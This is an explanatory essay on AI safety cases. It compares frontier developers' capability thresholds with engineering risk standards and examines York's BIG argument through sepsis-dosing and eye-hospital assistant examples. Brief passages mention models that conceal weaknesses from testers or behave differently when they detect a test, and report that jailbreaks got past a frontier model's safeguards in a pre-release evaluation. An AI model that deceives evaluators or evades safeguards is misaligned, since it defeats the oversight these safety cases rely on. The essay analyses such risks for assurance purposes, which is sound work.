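In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. They found that the frameworks often leave the definition of risk implicit. Most frameworks use thresholds, usually of capability, where the standards call for risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge how serious a risk is. Ziosi and colleagues also ask developers who mean "marginal" risk to state the baseline. Suppose criminals already disrupt 100 hospitals a year and a new model would raise the number to 102. The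 marginal risk is two hospitals a year and the total is 102, so a regulator who asks about "the risk" might be told either figure.

### Integrity levels and capability levels

An integrity level grades how dependable a safety function has to be. For example, suppose an unprotected factory boiler would reach bursting pressure once in ten years, and the company will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years (these figures are invented). An automatic shut-off must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the pressure climbs too high.

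IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that seldom have to act, level 1 covers failure rates between one in 10 and one in 100 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter. The boiler's shut-off needs level 2. The engineers then follow the standard's rules for designing and checking a function at that level.

Feakins and colleagues see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels as a potential analogue of integrity levels. The comparison partly works, because a higher level calls for stronger protection in both cases. But an integrity level describes the shut-off that reduces the risk, while a critical capability level describes the model that the safeguards have to contain. Engineers also derive the integrity level from how much risk they need to remove, whereas a frontier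 developer must have safeguards in place once its model crosses a capability threshold, even if it hasn't calculated how much those safeguards need to reduce the risk.

In Anthropic's scheme, more dangerous models need protection at a higher "AI Safety Level". A hospital manager who knew about integrity levels might instead think level 3 was a better grade than level 2.

Frontier developers' level numbers are also less comparable than integrity levels. A level 2 shut-off on a boiler and a level 2 brake on a crane meet the same target if both seldom have to act. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that frontier developers make their tiers similarly consistent, so that a given level would represent a similar risk in cybersecurity and in biology. Feakins and colleagues want industry standards to support the levels, like those carmakers have in ISO 26262, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations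 about integrity levels. Such standards would make the developers' levels analogous to integrity levels only if they specified how much risk the safeguards have to remove.

### A cyber capability level in engineering terms

If a developer announces that "the model has reached a high cyber capability level", an engineer learns very little of what they need to assess the risk. They would need a hazard and a hazardous event. ISO 26262 then rates the event by its severity, by exposure (how often people are in a situation where it could hurt them) and by how easily someone could still avert the harm.

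| Term | What the engineer can fill in | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software | The tools, networks and passwords the model can use |
| Hazardous event | Nothing | What starts an attack: a criminal who gets past the filters, for example, or an AI agent that strays beyond its task |
| Exposure | Nothing | How many people can use the model, how many would misuse it, and how many targets they could reach |
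| Severity | Very little | Whether a hospital would lose its booking system for an afternoon or its intensive-care equipment for a week |
| Control | Nothing | Which filters and checks on users exist, how often each fails, and whether the hospital could stop the attack itself |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing information matters. If the model is open to the public, 200 people a year might try to use it against hospitals. The filters stop 95% of them and the hospitals' own defences stop nine of the remaining ten, so one attack a year succeeds. If only vetted security companies can use the model, perhaps two people a year try. With the same capability level, filters and defences, an average of one attack succeeds every hundred years.

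This calculation is too simple for a real attacker. Someone who gets past the filters may publish the method, and the 95% figure would then no longer hold for any attacker. A security specialist would notice this problem, but an engineer used to valves wearing out might miss it.

The developer's sentence also has a use that the engineer's table lacks, because a developer can test for a capability before deciding who will use the model. McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind wanted its evaluations to give early warning, so that researchers had time to develop safeguards. It would be a mistake to treat that warning as a finished risk assessment.

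### Model, confidence, assurance and alignment

In AI, a model is usually a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the word in an older engineering sense, for a simplified description of how something works, such as a diagram of a reactor's cooling system. Validating such a model means checking that it is accurate enough for its purpose. If a safety engineer asks an AI company for a validated model of its system, the company might send test results for the network, when the engineer wanted a description of the network's surroundings and of how it could cause harm.

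"Confidence" has a similar problem. For a neural network, it may mean the score for one output, such as 97% that a shape is a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby mean confidence in an assessment. They want an assurance case to provide two judgments: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that answer. A change can improve one much more than the other. For example, adding a second, independently designed component probably makes a system much safer, but it is hard to show by how much, so confidence may rise only a little.

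People can badly underestimate a danger if they don't distinguish a claimed failure rate from their confidence in that claim. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, but if they are wrong, the true rate is one failure in 100,000 hours. The expected rate over both possibilities is about one failure in two million hours, which is 500 times the rate they claimed.

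For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance helps developers make a system safe, gives outside evaluators a basis for approving it, and lets users know why and under what conditions to trust it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) instead lists "assurance processes" among the measures that reduce risk, beside containment and controls on deployment. The two uses of the word overlap, since developers often find faults while gathering evidence. But a report that a filter works does not block any further attacks, so a developer who counted the filter and the report as two safeguards would overstate the protection.

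Alignment has no standard equivalent in safety engineering. Frontier researchers use it for the match between a model's goals or behaviour and what people want. McDermid and colleagues compare the trustworthiness argument with the "safety of the intended functionality", car engineers' term for whether a system is safe when nothing has broken. The comparison fits a model that misunderstands its instructions, much as a camera may produce poor images in fog, but not one that understands them and works against them, because a camera does not conceal its weaknesses from its testers. Such a model would be a safety problem by Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, but it would behave like the adversaries that security engineers study.

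York's use of "alignment" can also mislead. Feakins and colleagues call the whole frontier literature "alignment safety cases" and include the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. That template deals mainly with whether a model can help a human attacker, which has little to do with the model's goals.

### Disputes that survive translation

Defining terms clearly resolves some disagreements. Google DeepMind's early framework proposed a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues objected that, for such severe harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They then suggested reading "incident" as an occasion when a safeguard has to act. On that reading, blocking 50 requests for attack code counts as 50 incidents even though nobody is harmed, so the objection no longer applies.

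The disagreement about thresholds is harder to resolve. Ziosi and colleagues want every threshold tied to severity and likelihood. The European Union's code of practice for AI moves towards the engineers' vocabulary. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and to explain how these guide their decisions. But a capability threshold renamed as a risk criterion still lacks a likelihood, which Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet evaluate reliably.

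Developers also cannot simply adopt the existing standards. Ziosi and colleagues concede that these are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and change too slowly to keep up with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still says that emerging frontier practices are often misaligned with established risk management, and attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change.

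A common glossary would also not settle which harms a safety case has to cover. Feakins and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could cause harm far less severe than a catastrophe, such as psychological harm from flattering its users. They ask who decides which hazards count, and the question becomes pressing if a regulator is to evaluate the safety cases.

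## How does York's BIG argument build a safety case for a whole AI system?

The BIG argument puts the questions of which harms count and who should accept them at the top of the safety case. Habli and colleagues proposed it because they thought AI safety work had become fragmented, with no account of how the separate arguments fit together. Their template covers a whole AI system, from its effects on society to its model's training data. *The BIG Argument* combines three University of York methods: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for autonomous systems and AMLAS for machine-learning components.

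### Balanced, integrated and grounded

Each letter in BIG stands for a requirement. The B stands for balanced, which means the argument considers safety alongside other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives. Habli and colleagues want the people a system affects, or their representatives, to discuss the trade-offs, so that making the system safer doesn't cause unjustified harm to other values. One of their examples is a robot that helps people with physical disabilities to dress at home. If a remote support team could watch through the robot's camera, they would notice a fall sooner, but they would also see the user undressed. A balanced argument would record how much the team may see and why the user accepts it.

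In an integrated argument, a reader can trace how the ethical, engineering and technical parts depend on each other. For example, a doctor's worry about a patient should lead to a specific requirement on the model, and a surprising test result should be taken back to the doctor.

A grounded argument ties evidence about AI to established safety practice. For example, a network's 93% accuracy counts as evidence of safety only if someone shows which hazard the accuracy controls and why 93% is enough.

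Habli and colleagues illustrate the links with software for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned its policy, the rule it uses to choose a dose, by reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out which choices bring the most reward over time. One hazard is an abrupt change in the vasopressor dose. A sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Habli and colleagues detail this example only for the model, but their templates show what the higher levels would need.

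### How the modules connect

The BIG argument consists of modules, each with its own top claim. The claim of a lower module supports the module above it.

- **Ethics argument** (PRAISE): for its intended purpose, the use of the system will be ethically acceptable in its intended context.
  - **System argument** (SACE): the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
    - **Purpose-specific model argument** (AMLAS): the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment.
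      - An optional link leads from here to a general-purpose model argument.
    - **General-purpose model argument**: this covers the capabilities of a model with no fixed use.

One ethics argument can rest on several system arguments. For example, an aviation navigation service might need one for its equipment on the ground and another for the equipment in the aircraft. Each system argument rests on one or more model arguments of either kind.

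The optional link is for a company that adapts a general-purpose model to one job. If a hospital's supplier trained a large language model further to summarise intensive-care notes, the supplier would argue that the summaries are safe in the purpose-specific module and could use the link to draw on claims about the underlying model. The sepsis software doesn't need the link if its developers trained it from scratch. If a company leaves the general-purpose model unchanged and has it look up documents before it answers, Habli and colleagues suggest justifying that arrangement in the purpose-specific module too.

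The diagrams also contain small black squares called assurance claim points. Each one marks something the argument relies on and points to a separate confidence argument that gives reasons to trust it. For example, the system argument includes a claim that the engineers have dealt with every hazardous scenario on a list. A square on the link to that list points to an argument about how the engineers drew it up, reviewed it and kept it up to date. In the GSN example of the insulin pump, the completeness of the hazard list was an assumption with no argument to support it. Here the author has to defend it, but does so in the separate argument, which keeps the main one short enough to follow. The drawback is that the main diagram looks equally convincing whether the confidence arguments are strong or weak, so a reviewer has to read every one.

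### The ethics argument

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) bases PRAISE on four principles from medical ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports all four. Under PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". An objection counts only if it would be reasonable among people who treat one another as equals.

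The last column of this table applies each module to the sepsis software.

| Module | What the author has to show | Sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Each group that is supposed to benefit really does, and someone monitors whether this continues | Evidence that more patients recover, not just a hope that they will |
| Non-maleficence | Nobody suffers unjustified harm; the author gives the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard | Abrupt dose changes, but also leaked records and worse advice for patients who are rare in the data |
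| Human autonomy | The system doesn't manipulate or deceive people, they can give or refuse consent, and they can stop it | Doctors have the time and knowledge to overrule a dose |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | No group of patients takes the risk while others get the benefit |
| Transparency | People can find out how the developers made their decisions and how the system reached its output | Why the developers chose these patients' records, and what led to a particular dose |

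Justice has priority. The beneficence module produces a table of who gains, the non-maleficence module a table of who bears risk, and the autonomy module a table of who loses control. The justice argument combines these tables in three steps.

1. Remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation. If the developer can't arrange this, Porter and colleagues assume that the system should not go into use.
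2. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A robo-taxi that wheelchair users can't board would fail this check, even if its passengers as a whole were better off.
3. Reach agreement on what remains. Specialists and affected people move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and the technical, legal and financial facts. They adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium and associate it with John Rawls.

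Porter and colleagues illustrate the third step with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. Residents might agree to it if, for example, the council published air-quality measurements and human taxi drivers who lost work received retraining.

Porter and colleagues also reply to Munn, who called ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. PRAISE gives the principles definite meanings and a place in an engineering document. It can constrain developers only if a regulator or customer refuses systems that fail, and Porter and colleagues can only point to signs that regulators are moving in this direction.

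### The system argument

York first issued its *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in 2022. The 2026 version, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, divides its top claim into two parts, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it.

To define the context, engineers describe what the system does autonomously, the surroundings it works in and the scenarios it will meet there. The right level of detail is hard to find. If engineers note that an office has walls but not what the walls are made of, they may not notice that a robot's laser sensor can miss a glass one. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

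For software in intensive care, the context includes how staff actually work. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous infusions in which the official procedure required nurses to wait for a written prescription. In an emergency, a doctor might tell a nurse to start the drug, and the doctor would write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

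Within that context, the argument addresses the hazards. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system. For the sepsis software, one might be a patient recovering from low blood pressure, a ten-minute-old blood-pressure reading and a decision to halve the dose. The engineers then write a "safe operating concept", which sets out requirements and limits to deal with all the hazardous scenarios.

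They pass these requirements down from the whole system to its subsystems and components. At each level they have to show that the requirements keep their original intent and that the design has not added new ways to fail. Habli and colleagues give testable requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires. It must find 95% of the active fires it photographs and raise no more false alarms than the current service's average of 52 a month. A more sensitive detector finds more fires but also raises more false alarms, so meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

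The model doesn't have to meet every requirement by itself. In a drone that uses AI to stabilise its flight, a monitor can block any sudden, extreme command to the propellers, so the engineers have to prove less about the AI.

When the system is outside its defined context, it has to detect this, hand over control safely and follow a plan that keeps the risk as low as possible. For example, if the sepsis software was trained only on data from adults and a nurse enters a child's details, it should alert a doctor and not recommend a dose.

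SACE leaves two gaps for other work to fill. Its top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities stop before the system goes into use, so the hospital needs a separate process for monitoring and updates. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

### The model argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for assuring a machine-learning component. One of its examples is a self-driving car's pedestrian detector.

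1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. One might be that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies the people on or near it in their correct positions. The safety case for the whole car has to show that this requirement is the right one.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into measurable targets. The detector might have to place a person to within five pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting. Experts or simulations check that a model that met the targets would also meet the original requirement.
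3. **Data.** The team shows that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is difficult even for a simple task. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to cover. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came 93.6% from men.
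4. **Learning.** The team trains several candidate models, tests them on data kept out of training and records the reasons for its choices.
5. **Verification.** Testers try to make the chosen model fail on data that its developers have never seen. Developers who knew the test cases could correct those cases without correcting the general weakness behind them.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the system and checks that it still meets the requirements from stage 1.

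*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the part of an emergency-braking system that recognises pedestrians. It reports that completing the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists this safety case alongside studies of the wildfire satellite and of a sepsis system called the AI Clinician.

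AMLAS organises the evidence about a learned component but doesn't make the component easier to understand, so Bloomfield and Rushby's objection that testing from the outside gives very little confidence still applies to stage 5. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. AMLAS also focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The 2021 guidance suggests that reinforcement learning may benefit too, particularly from the advice on requirements and data. The sepsis team relied most on the advice about learning, so their example extends AMLAS beyond its main intended use.

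### Retraining the sepsis model

The team compared the first learned policy with what clinicians had done for the same patients. They counted a change between consecutive doses as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The policy recommended large changes more than ten times as often as the clinicians made them.

| Who chose the dose | Cases with a large change | Share of 2,160 cases |
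|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| First learned policy | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained policy | 170 | 8% |

A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a number called the loss. In the first version, the loss measured errors in the model's estimates of how good each dose was, with a penalty for extreme estimates. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes:

penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

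The vertical bars mean that the penalty depends on the size of the change, not its direction. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5, 0.25λ for a change of 1.0 and λ for a change of 1.75. The team chooses λ. If it is too small, the penalty doesn't affect the model's choices, and if it is too large, the model may keep the dose steady when the patient needs a change. The team also altered the model's inputs, removing the time step and adding the relative change in dose. The fall from 35% to 8% is therefore the result of both changes, not the penalty alone.

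The example shows how a danger that doctors recognise can be traced to a term in an equation, but it is much weaker evidence that the software is safe. Habli and colleagues call 8% "much closer to the clinicians' behaviour", but it is almost three times the clinicians' rate, and they don't say what rate would be acceptable. The AMLAS guidance suggests that one way to set such a limit is to compare the software with an existing system. If the limit were "no worse than clinicians", the retrained policy would fail.

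Matching the clinicians' rate would not show that the policy was safe either, because some of their 60 large changes may have been necessary and the policy could make 60 in the wrong patients. The figures also come from past cases, so no patient received the doses the software recommended, and they do not show whether anyone would have recovered faster. The team tested the retrained policy on the same cases in which it had found the problem. Stage 5 of AMLAS calls for data the developers have not seen, so the 8% looks more like a development result than final verification.

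The penalty also discourages large changes without preventing them. A guard could block all of them, but that would endanger a patient who needed one. A better design might send every large change to a doctor for approval. Its safety would then depend on whether the doctor had enough time and information to disagree, so the argument would return from the model to the autonomy module.

### Can a developer trade safety away?

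In most safety cases, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. In the BIG argument, that claim supports a wider ethical claim. A safety engineer might worry that a developer could use the ethical claim to excuse a dangerous product. For example, a hospital short of staff might argue that faster treatment for everyone justifies a few more overdoses.

Porter and colleagues reply that safety is already part of ethics, since avoiding harm is an ethical aim. Putting ethics at the top also reveals some trade-offs that developers might otherwise make without telling anyone. Suppose the sepsis software saved 20 lives a year overall but caused two extra deaths among patients with a rare heart condition. Those patients would appear in the justice argument as a group that bears the risk, and the hospital would have to explain what they get in return. The other principles can also make the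 system safer. For example, Habli and colleagues point out that human oversight protects patients less than the safety case assumes if doctors can't realistically overrule the software.

PRAISE contains several protections against trading safety away. Developers have to manage hazards as far as possible before considering trade-offs, which may include only "tolerable" remaining risk. Porter and colleagues also quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The modules are also ordered so that the safety claim supports the ethical claim, which fails if the safety claim does. A regulator concerned only with safety could review the system argument alone and reject the software on that basis.

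The argument's weak point is how it decides which risks are tolerable. PRAISE doesn't set a limit, and Porter and colleagues describe the limits for harms such as psychological damage and loss of privacy as an open research question. SACE needs an outside definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues say must account for ethics and the trade-off between new risks and possible benefits. The ethics argument therefore needs risks that someone has already judged tolerable, but the system argument needs an ethical judgment to decide what is tolerable. A careful team can revise the two arguments in turn until both are sound, but a careless team could see that its model makes abrupt changes in 8% of cases and then decide that 10% is tolerable.

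Putting safety back at the top of the argument would not solve this, because "acceptably safe" also depends on a threshold, and the ALARP principle already lets a developer weigh risk against cost. But under PRAISE the developer also weighs privacy, fairness and convenience, which gives them more possible reasons to accept a higher risk. A regulator could remove much of the danger by having someone independent set the threshold before the test results arrive and requiring a published reason for any later change.

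The agreement on trade-offs has a similar weakness. Porter and colleagues recognise that rich and powerful participants could dominate it, and suggest that everyone imagine not knowing their own position in society. That would be hard for a company that has already paid for the software. Habli and colleagues also concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Porter and colleagues tried PRAISE only on their imaginary robo-taxi service, where no developer stood to lose money by putting safety first.

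## What does the BIG argument say about a frontier model, and is it enough?

The team behind the sepsis software trained its own model for one job. Many hospitals and companies will instead pay to use a general-purpose model that someone else trained. The BIG argument has a separate module for these models, and most of the module's content comes from frontier AI researchers, not from York.

### The module's claim

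The module's top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". The author of a safety case lists the capabilities and supports the claim for each one in either of two ways. In outline:

- **Goal**: the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.
  - **Context**: a definition of "unacceptable outcomes".
  - **Strategy**: argue over each capability in turn, using one of the next two goals.
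    - **Goal**: the capability is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome.
    - **Goal**: one or more controls reduce the risk of such an outcome.
      - **Context**: a definition of "credible AI adviser", if the author relies on one.

Habli and colleagues adapted this from the four families of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. One branch covers only inability, and the other covers restrictions around the model, the model's trustworthy behaviour and supervision by AI advisers. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that filters and monitoring stop criminals from using the model's ability to write attack code.

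Redrawing the argument in GSN adds little to the reasoning, but it makes the author define the terms. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, but in the BIG module an "unacceptable outcome" could also be one patient harmed by one wrong answer. A reviewer can't judge the argument without knowing which the author means. Habli and colleagues also complain that frontier researchers rarely define "capability". Following the 2025 International AI Safety Report, they define it as the tasks an AI system can perform and how well it performs them.

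Habli and colleagues add that descriptions of dangerous capabilities often mix facts about a model with facts about society. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns a model that significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. This help leads to harm only if the non-expert also wants to hurt people and can obtain the materials. They conclude that the model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm".

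That is reasonable, but it makes the module's top claim hard to interpret. If no model can produce harm on its own, every model satisfies the literal claim. The claim is informative only if the author says who might use the model, with what tools and under what safeguards. Those details belong to the system argument, so the two modules are harder to separate than they appear in the diagram.

Arguing over one capability at a time also depends on a complete list of capabilities, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Two capabilities may be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. For example, a model may do little damage if it can find weaknesses in software but loses track after ten minutes, or if it can work unattended for days but can't find weaknesses. Habli and colleagues do not explain how to show that the list is complete.

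### A hospital assistant on a commercial model

Habli and colleagues do not take a general-purpose model through all the modules, so the example below is invented. An eye hospital wants an assistant to exchange messages with patients in the week after cataract surgery. The assistant asks about pain, redness and changes in vision, and alerts a nurse if there is a warning sign. The main danger is an infection inside the eye, which can destroy sight within days. The hospital pays a company for access to a large language model and has the model consult the hospital's guidance before it answers.

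A British hospital would have to do some of this work anyway. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, manufacturers and healthcare providers have to complete a clinical safety case for digital products.

| Module | What the hospital argues | Evidence it can gather | Evidence that normally only the model's developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients get quicker follow-up, and no group bears most of the risk | Discussions with patients; missed infections by age and language | Which groups and languages the training data covers; what the company does with patients' messages |
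| System | A nurse sees patients with warning signs, even if the assistant makes a mistake | A hazard analysis; a trial alongside nurses | Plans to change or withdraw the model; faults that other customers have reported |
| Purpose-specific model | With the hospital's instructions and guidance, the model reliably asks the right questions and recognises warning signs | Results from simulated conversations | The training data, including whether it contained the test conversations |
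| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | The developer's published reports; the hospital's own attempts to get past the safeguards | Full test results, tests without safeguards, and checks for deception |

The hospital could support the system argument by running the assistant beside its nurses without acting on its output. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes this kind of trial. Doctors worked alongside AI products using anonymised patient data, but did not use the products' output to make decisions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, on the danger of invented facts, recommends grounding AI in verified data and keeping human oversight. The hospital's guidance would provide the verified data, and its nurses would provide the oversight if they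 have time to respond.

The hospital couldn't avoid clinical hazards by limiting the assistant to administrative tasks. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for health assistants that talk to patients, warns evaluators that even a request for a repeat prescription may be clinically important if the patient mentions a worrying symptom. Similarly, a patient who only wants to move an appointment may mention that her eye is red.

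The hospital could also add a guard, such as the two small language models that check each answer in *CareGuardAI* (2026). One scores clinical danger on a five-level scale adapted from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and the other looks for invented facts and faulty reasoning. But both run on the same version of Meta's Llama model, so they could both miss the same mistake. A simple program that keeps the conversation open until the patient has answered every question would catch fewer kinds of mistake, but it wouldn't share the language models' weaknesses.

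### Where the chain from patient to model breaks

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and ten of them develop a serious infection. The hospital will tolerate the assistant missing one of these infections every ten years, or one in every 100 infections. The argument then starts with the patient and works towards the model, as follows.

1. Harm: a patient loses the sight in one eye.
2. Hazardous event: the assistant ends a conversation with an infected patient without alerting a nurse.
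3. Cause: the assistant never asked about redness, or asked in a way that confused the patient.
4. Requirement: the assistant misses at most one infected patient in 100.
5. Test: the assistant gets through about 300 simulated conversations with infected patients without missing one. If the simulated patients are realistic, this gives 95% confidence that it meets the requirement.
6. Explanation: something in the model's training makes it ask about redness reliably.

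Researchers already write tests that connect steps 3 and 5. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), the instructions for judging a clinical conversation list hazardous scenarios that the assistant must avoid, such as failing to ask explicitly about eye redness, or asking about it alongside other questions so that the confused patient answers only one. The judge is instructed to lean towards finding a hazard, because missing one is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

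The argument fails between steps 5 and 6. If the hospital runs its 300 conversations in March and the developer updates the model in April, the results describe a model that the hospital no longer uses. Repeating the conversations every night would catch only the changes that show up in them. The hospital doesn't know why the March model asked about redness, so it has no reason to expect the April model to do the same.

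The general-purpose module doesn't repair this break, because the developer's evidence is mostly about other outcomes. Frontier developers test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and both branches of the module suit a model that can do too much. When an assistant forgets a question, the hazard is an inability, so inability offers no reassurance. The author could define "unacceptable outcome" to include missed infections, but the developer has no particular reason to test for them unless it knows that an eye hospital will use its model.

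However, the hospital does need the developer's evidence about deception, because running more conversations can't rule out that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The BIG argument makes the link from the purpose-specific module to the general-purpose module optional, but for a commercial model it should be compulsory. Otherwise, the hospital could follow the template and still leave its biggest gap in evidence unfilled.

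### An architecture without a complete case

The 2025 paper came with no complete safety case for a frontier system. Its only detailed evidence about a frontier model is a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American AI safety institutes carried out in 2024. The institutes examined the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The American institute found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safeguards, could make the model assist with potentially harmful requests.

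This result counts against the safeguards. Habli and colleagues respond that technical safeguards are only one of several kinds of control, and that someone has to justify and review the claim that the controls together are sufficient. They do not attempt this for Claude. They report that jailbreaks worked, but do not say which other controls would limit the damage or how much risk would remain. The sepsis example, which follows one danger into the model's training, is much more informative.

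The paper also gives little guidance on how to judge an evaluation. York's own methods support the other three modules, but the general-purpose module has nothing comparable on how hard evaluators should try to break a model, who should employ them, or how to estimate risk from a jailbreak success rate. Habli and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They cite AISI's view that it is still difficult to draw out a model's capabilities and assess confidence in the evidence, and they say that arguments for frontier models have not yet had independent scrutiny.

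The borrowed arguments also have known weaknesses, and drawing them in GSN makes them easier to inspect without making them stronger. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 examples on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

The BIG paper aims to provide an architecture, and its conclusion calls case studies on actual AI systems an urgent need. Habli described BIG as an "actionable position paper" and a first step when the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) announced it. By that standard, leaving out a complete frontier case is forgivable. But the same announcement called BIG a "sustainable, scalable and practical solution", and for frontier models nobody can know that until someone has built a case with it. In the hospital example, the architecture helped identify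 missing evidence but gave the hospital no way to obtain it.

### What has followed

Habli and colleagues released the paper in March 2025 and revised it twice within three weeks. In mid-2026, the University of York still offered the same paper as its guidance, along with a short brochure. No regulator or AI company appears to have publicly adopted BIG, and most published work that builds on it comes from York. Published criticism of BIG also seems scarce, perhaps only because few people outside York have tried to use it.

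*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) is the closest follow-up to the hospital's problem. It uses BIG as the basis for advice to engineers who build closed-source models into safety-critical systems, including clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. It says that the way companies develop these models can be too complex for established assurance methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, presents a case study on deceptive models and weapons capabilities, but it draws on existing theoretical sketches, so the call for case studies on actual systems is still largely unanswered.

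A separate group has approached the problem from the other direction, by classifying what goes into a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence into types. Most of the group work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They cite York's work on ethics arguments but do not include BIG in their main comparison with earlier approaches. Applied to the eye hospital, their types of claim and argument look like this:

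| Part | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The assistant is at least as safe as follow-up by nurses |
| Claim | Constrained | The assistant is safe for adults who write in English after routine surgery |
| Claim | Capability-limited | The assistant cannot change a prescription |
| Argument | Demonstrative | The model, the guard and the nurses each do their part, and together they protect the patient |
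| Argument | Comparative | The assistant misses no more infections than nurses do |
| Argument | Causal | Combined questions caused the missed infections, and the hospital has stopped the assistant from combining them |
| Argument | Risk-based | The expected number of missed infections is within the tolerated limit |
| Argument | Normative | The hospital has followed a recognised standard |

There are seven types of evidence: tests, comparisons, expert judgment, mathematical proof, calculations from risk models, records from real use, and explanations of how the model works internally. Lee and colleagues let the types overlap because a real safety case usually combines several.

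They also separate limits that come from the model's own behaviour from limits that someone builds around it, whereas BIG groups trustworthy behaviour and external restrictions together as risk controls. The distinction matters to the hospital because an update could remove a model's learned refusal to change prescriptions, but an assistant with no connection to the prescription system cannot change them, whatever the developer does to the model.

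The review found three common faults. Authors often claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. For example, a comparison with nurses means little if nobody has measured how many infections nurses miss. Authors also don't consistently state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is. Finally, at most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release.

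Lee and colleagues therefore want every safety case to state its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the events that require a new assessment. This would supplement BIG, which treats a safety case as a living document but leaves others to decide what should trigger a revision. The hospital still can't determine from their types how much evidence is enough, and their own case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone. A trigger such as "repeat the 300 conversations after every update" works only if the hospital knows about the update. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may change their models without notice, so the hospital would need a contract that keeps the model fixed or requires the developer to announce each change in advance.

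## How do ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 treat a pretrained model inside a vehicle?

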